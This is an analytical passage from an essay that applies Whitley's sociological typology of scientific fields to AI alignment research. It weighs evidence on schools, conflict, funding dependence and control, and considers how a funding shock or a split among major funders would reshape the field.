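The ratings for strategic dependence come from evidence about careers and funding. The two types also lead to different predictions about schools of thought and conflict, so checking those predictions is a partly independent test of the label.

| | Fragmented adhocracy | Polycentric oligarchy | What alignment researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | People join and leave groups easily | Members stay loyal to leaders who control separate posts | They have leaders but can move between agendas |
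| Conflict | Wide but mild | Wide and intense | They disagree about fundamentals but seldom try to stop each other's work |
| Control | Personal, loose and local | Personal, through a leader | They rely on personal recommendations, while labs add formal rules |

If *Implementations in Machine Ethics* describes polycentric oligarchies correctly, their schools should communicate little with one another. Transformer describes something similar in AI safety, with research gathered around a few small clusters. But alignment researchers in different groups do read and answer one another, as the advocates of ambitious and pragmatic interpretability did.

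The 2025 *Shallow Review* also grouped agendas less by charismatic figure and more by type of solution than before. This may only reflect a preference for a tidier list, but it may also suggest that alignment is less organised around individual leaders than German psychology was before 1933, which would have been difficult to describe without grouping the work by professor.

Conflict in alignment is milder than one would expect in a polycentric oligarchy. Dan Hendrycks has criticised the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team did not ask others to stop ambitious work when it changed course. This fits a fragmented adhocracy better. However, Whitley expects intense conflict when people compete for the same resources. Alignment funding has been growing fast, so leaders can all get money and have less reason to attack each other.

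A fall in funding would be a good test of which type fits alignment. If alignment is a polycentric oligarchy, the leaders would probably start to argue over which research agendas should continue, and their students and staff would probably take sides. If it is a fragmented adhocracy, more people would probably look quietly for support from universities, companies or governments. A crash in the value of AI companies might provide this test, because several large donors' fortunes depend on those companies.

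Evidence about control does little to distinguish the types, because researchers rely on personal contacts in both. Alignment researchers control their own forum, which counts slightly against a fragmented adhocracy, since Fry found that such communities have less control over their channels of communication. Neither type predicts the formal rules that labs now impose, such as levels of access for outside evaluators. The labs made these rules because they own the models, so the rules are further evidence that the typology leaves out something important about employers.

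Outside the labs, the ratings best fit a polycentric oligarchy, but the rival schools expected of that type are largely missing. The most likely explanation is that newcomers depend on a few people who know and advise one another, rather than on leaders who each control a separate part of the field. Those few people support several agendas at once, so researchers can disagree about priorities without joining opposing camps. Alignment outside the labs therefore looks like an oligarchy with one loosely connected centre. In Whitley's table, strategic dependence is high whether people depend on one group or on several rival leaders, so the table cannot distinguish between the two.

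This difference could affect how well researchers resist a funder's bad judgement. *Polycentric structure and informal norms* (2015) argues that political pressure from outside and self-interested funders are likely to distort science only slightly as long as science keeps its many centres and informal norms. "Polycentric" here describes the organisation of the whole scientific community, a broader meaning than in Whitley's typology. Alignment researchers have less of this protection if their main funders and advisers tend to make the same mistakes, even though those funders now pay for competing approaches.

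The centre could also split. If Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, for instance, came to support opposing agendas, each with its own institutes, fellowships and staff, a young researcher would have to choose between them early in her career. Alignment would resemble German psychology much more closely. If many smaller funders with independent advisers appeared instead, she could find support without satisfying either group, and fragmented adhocracy would describe the field better.
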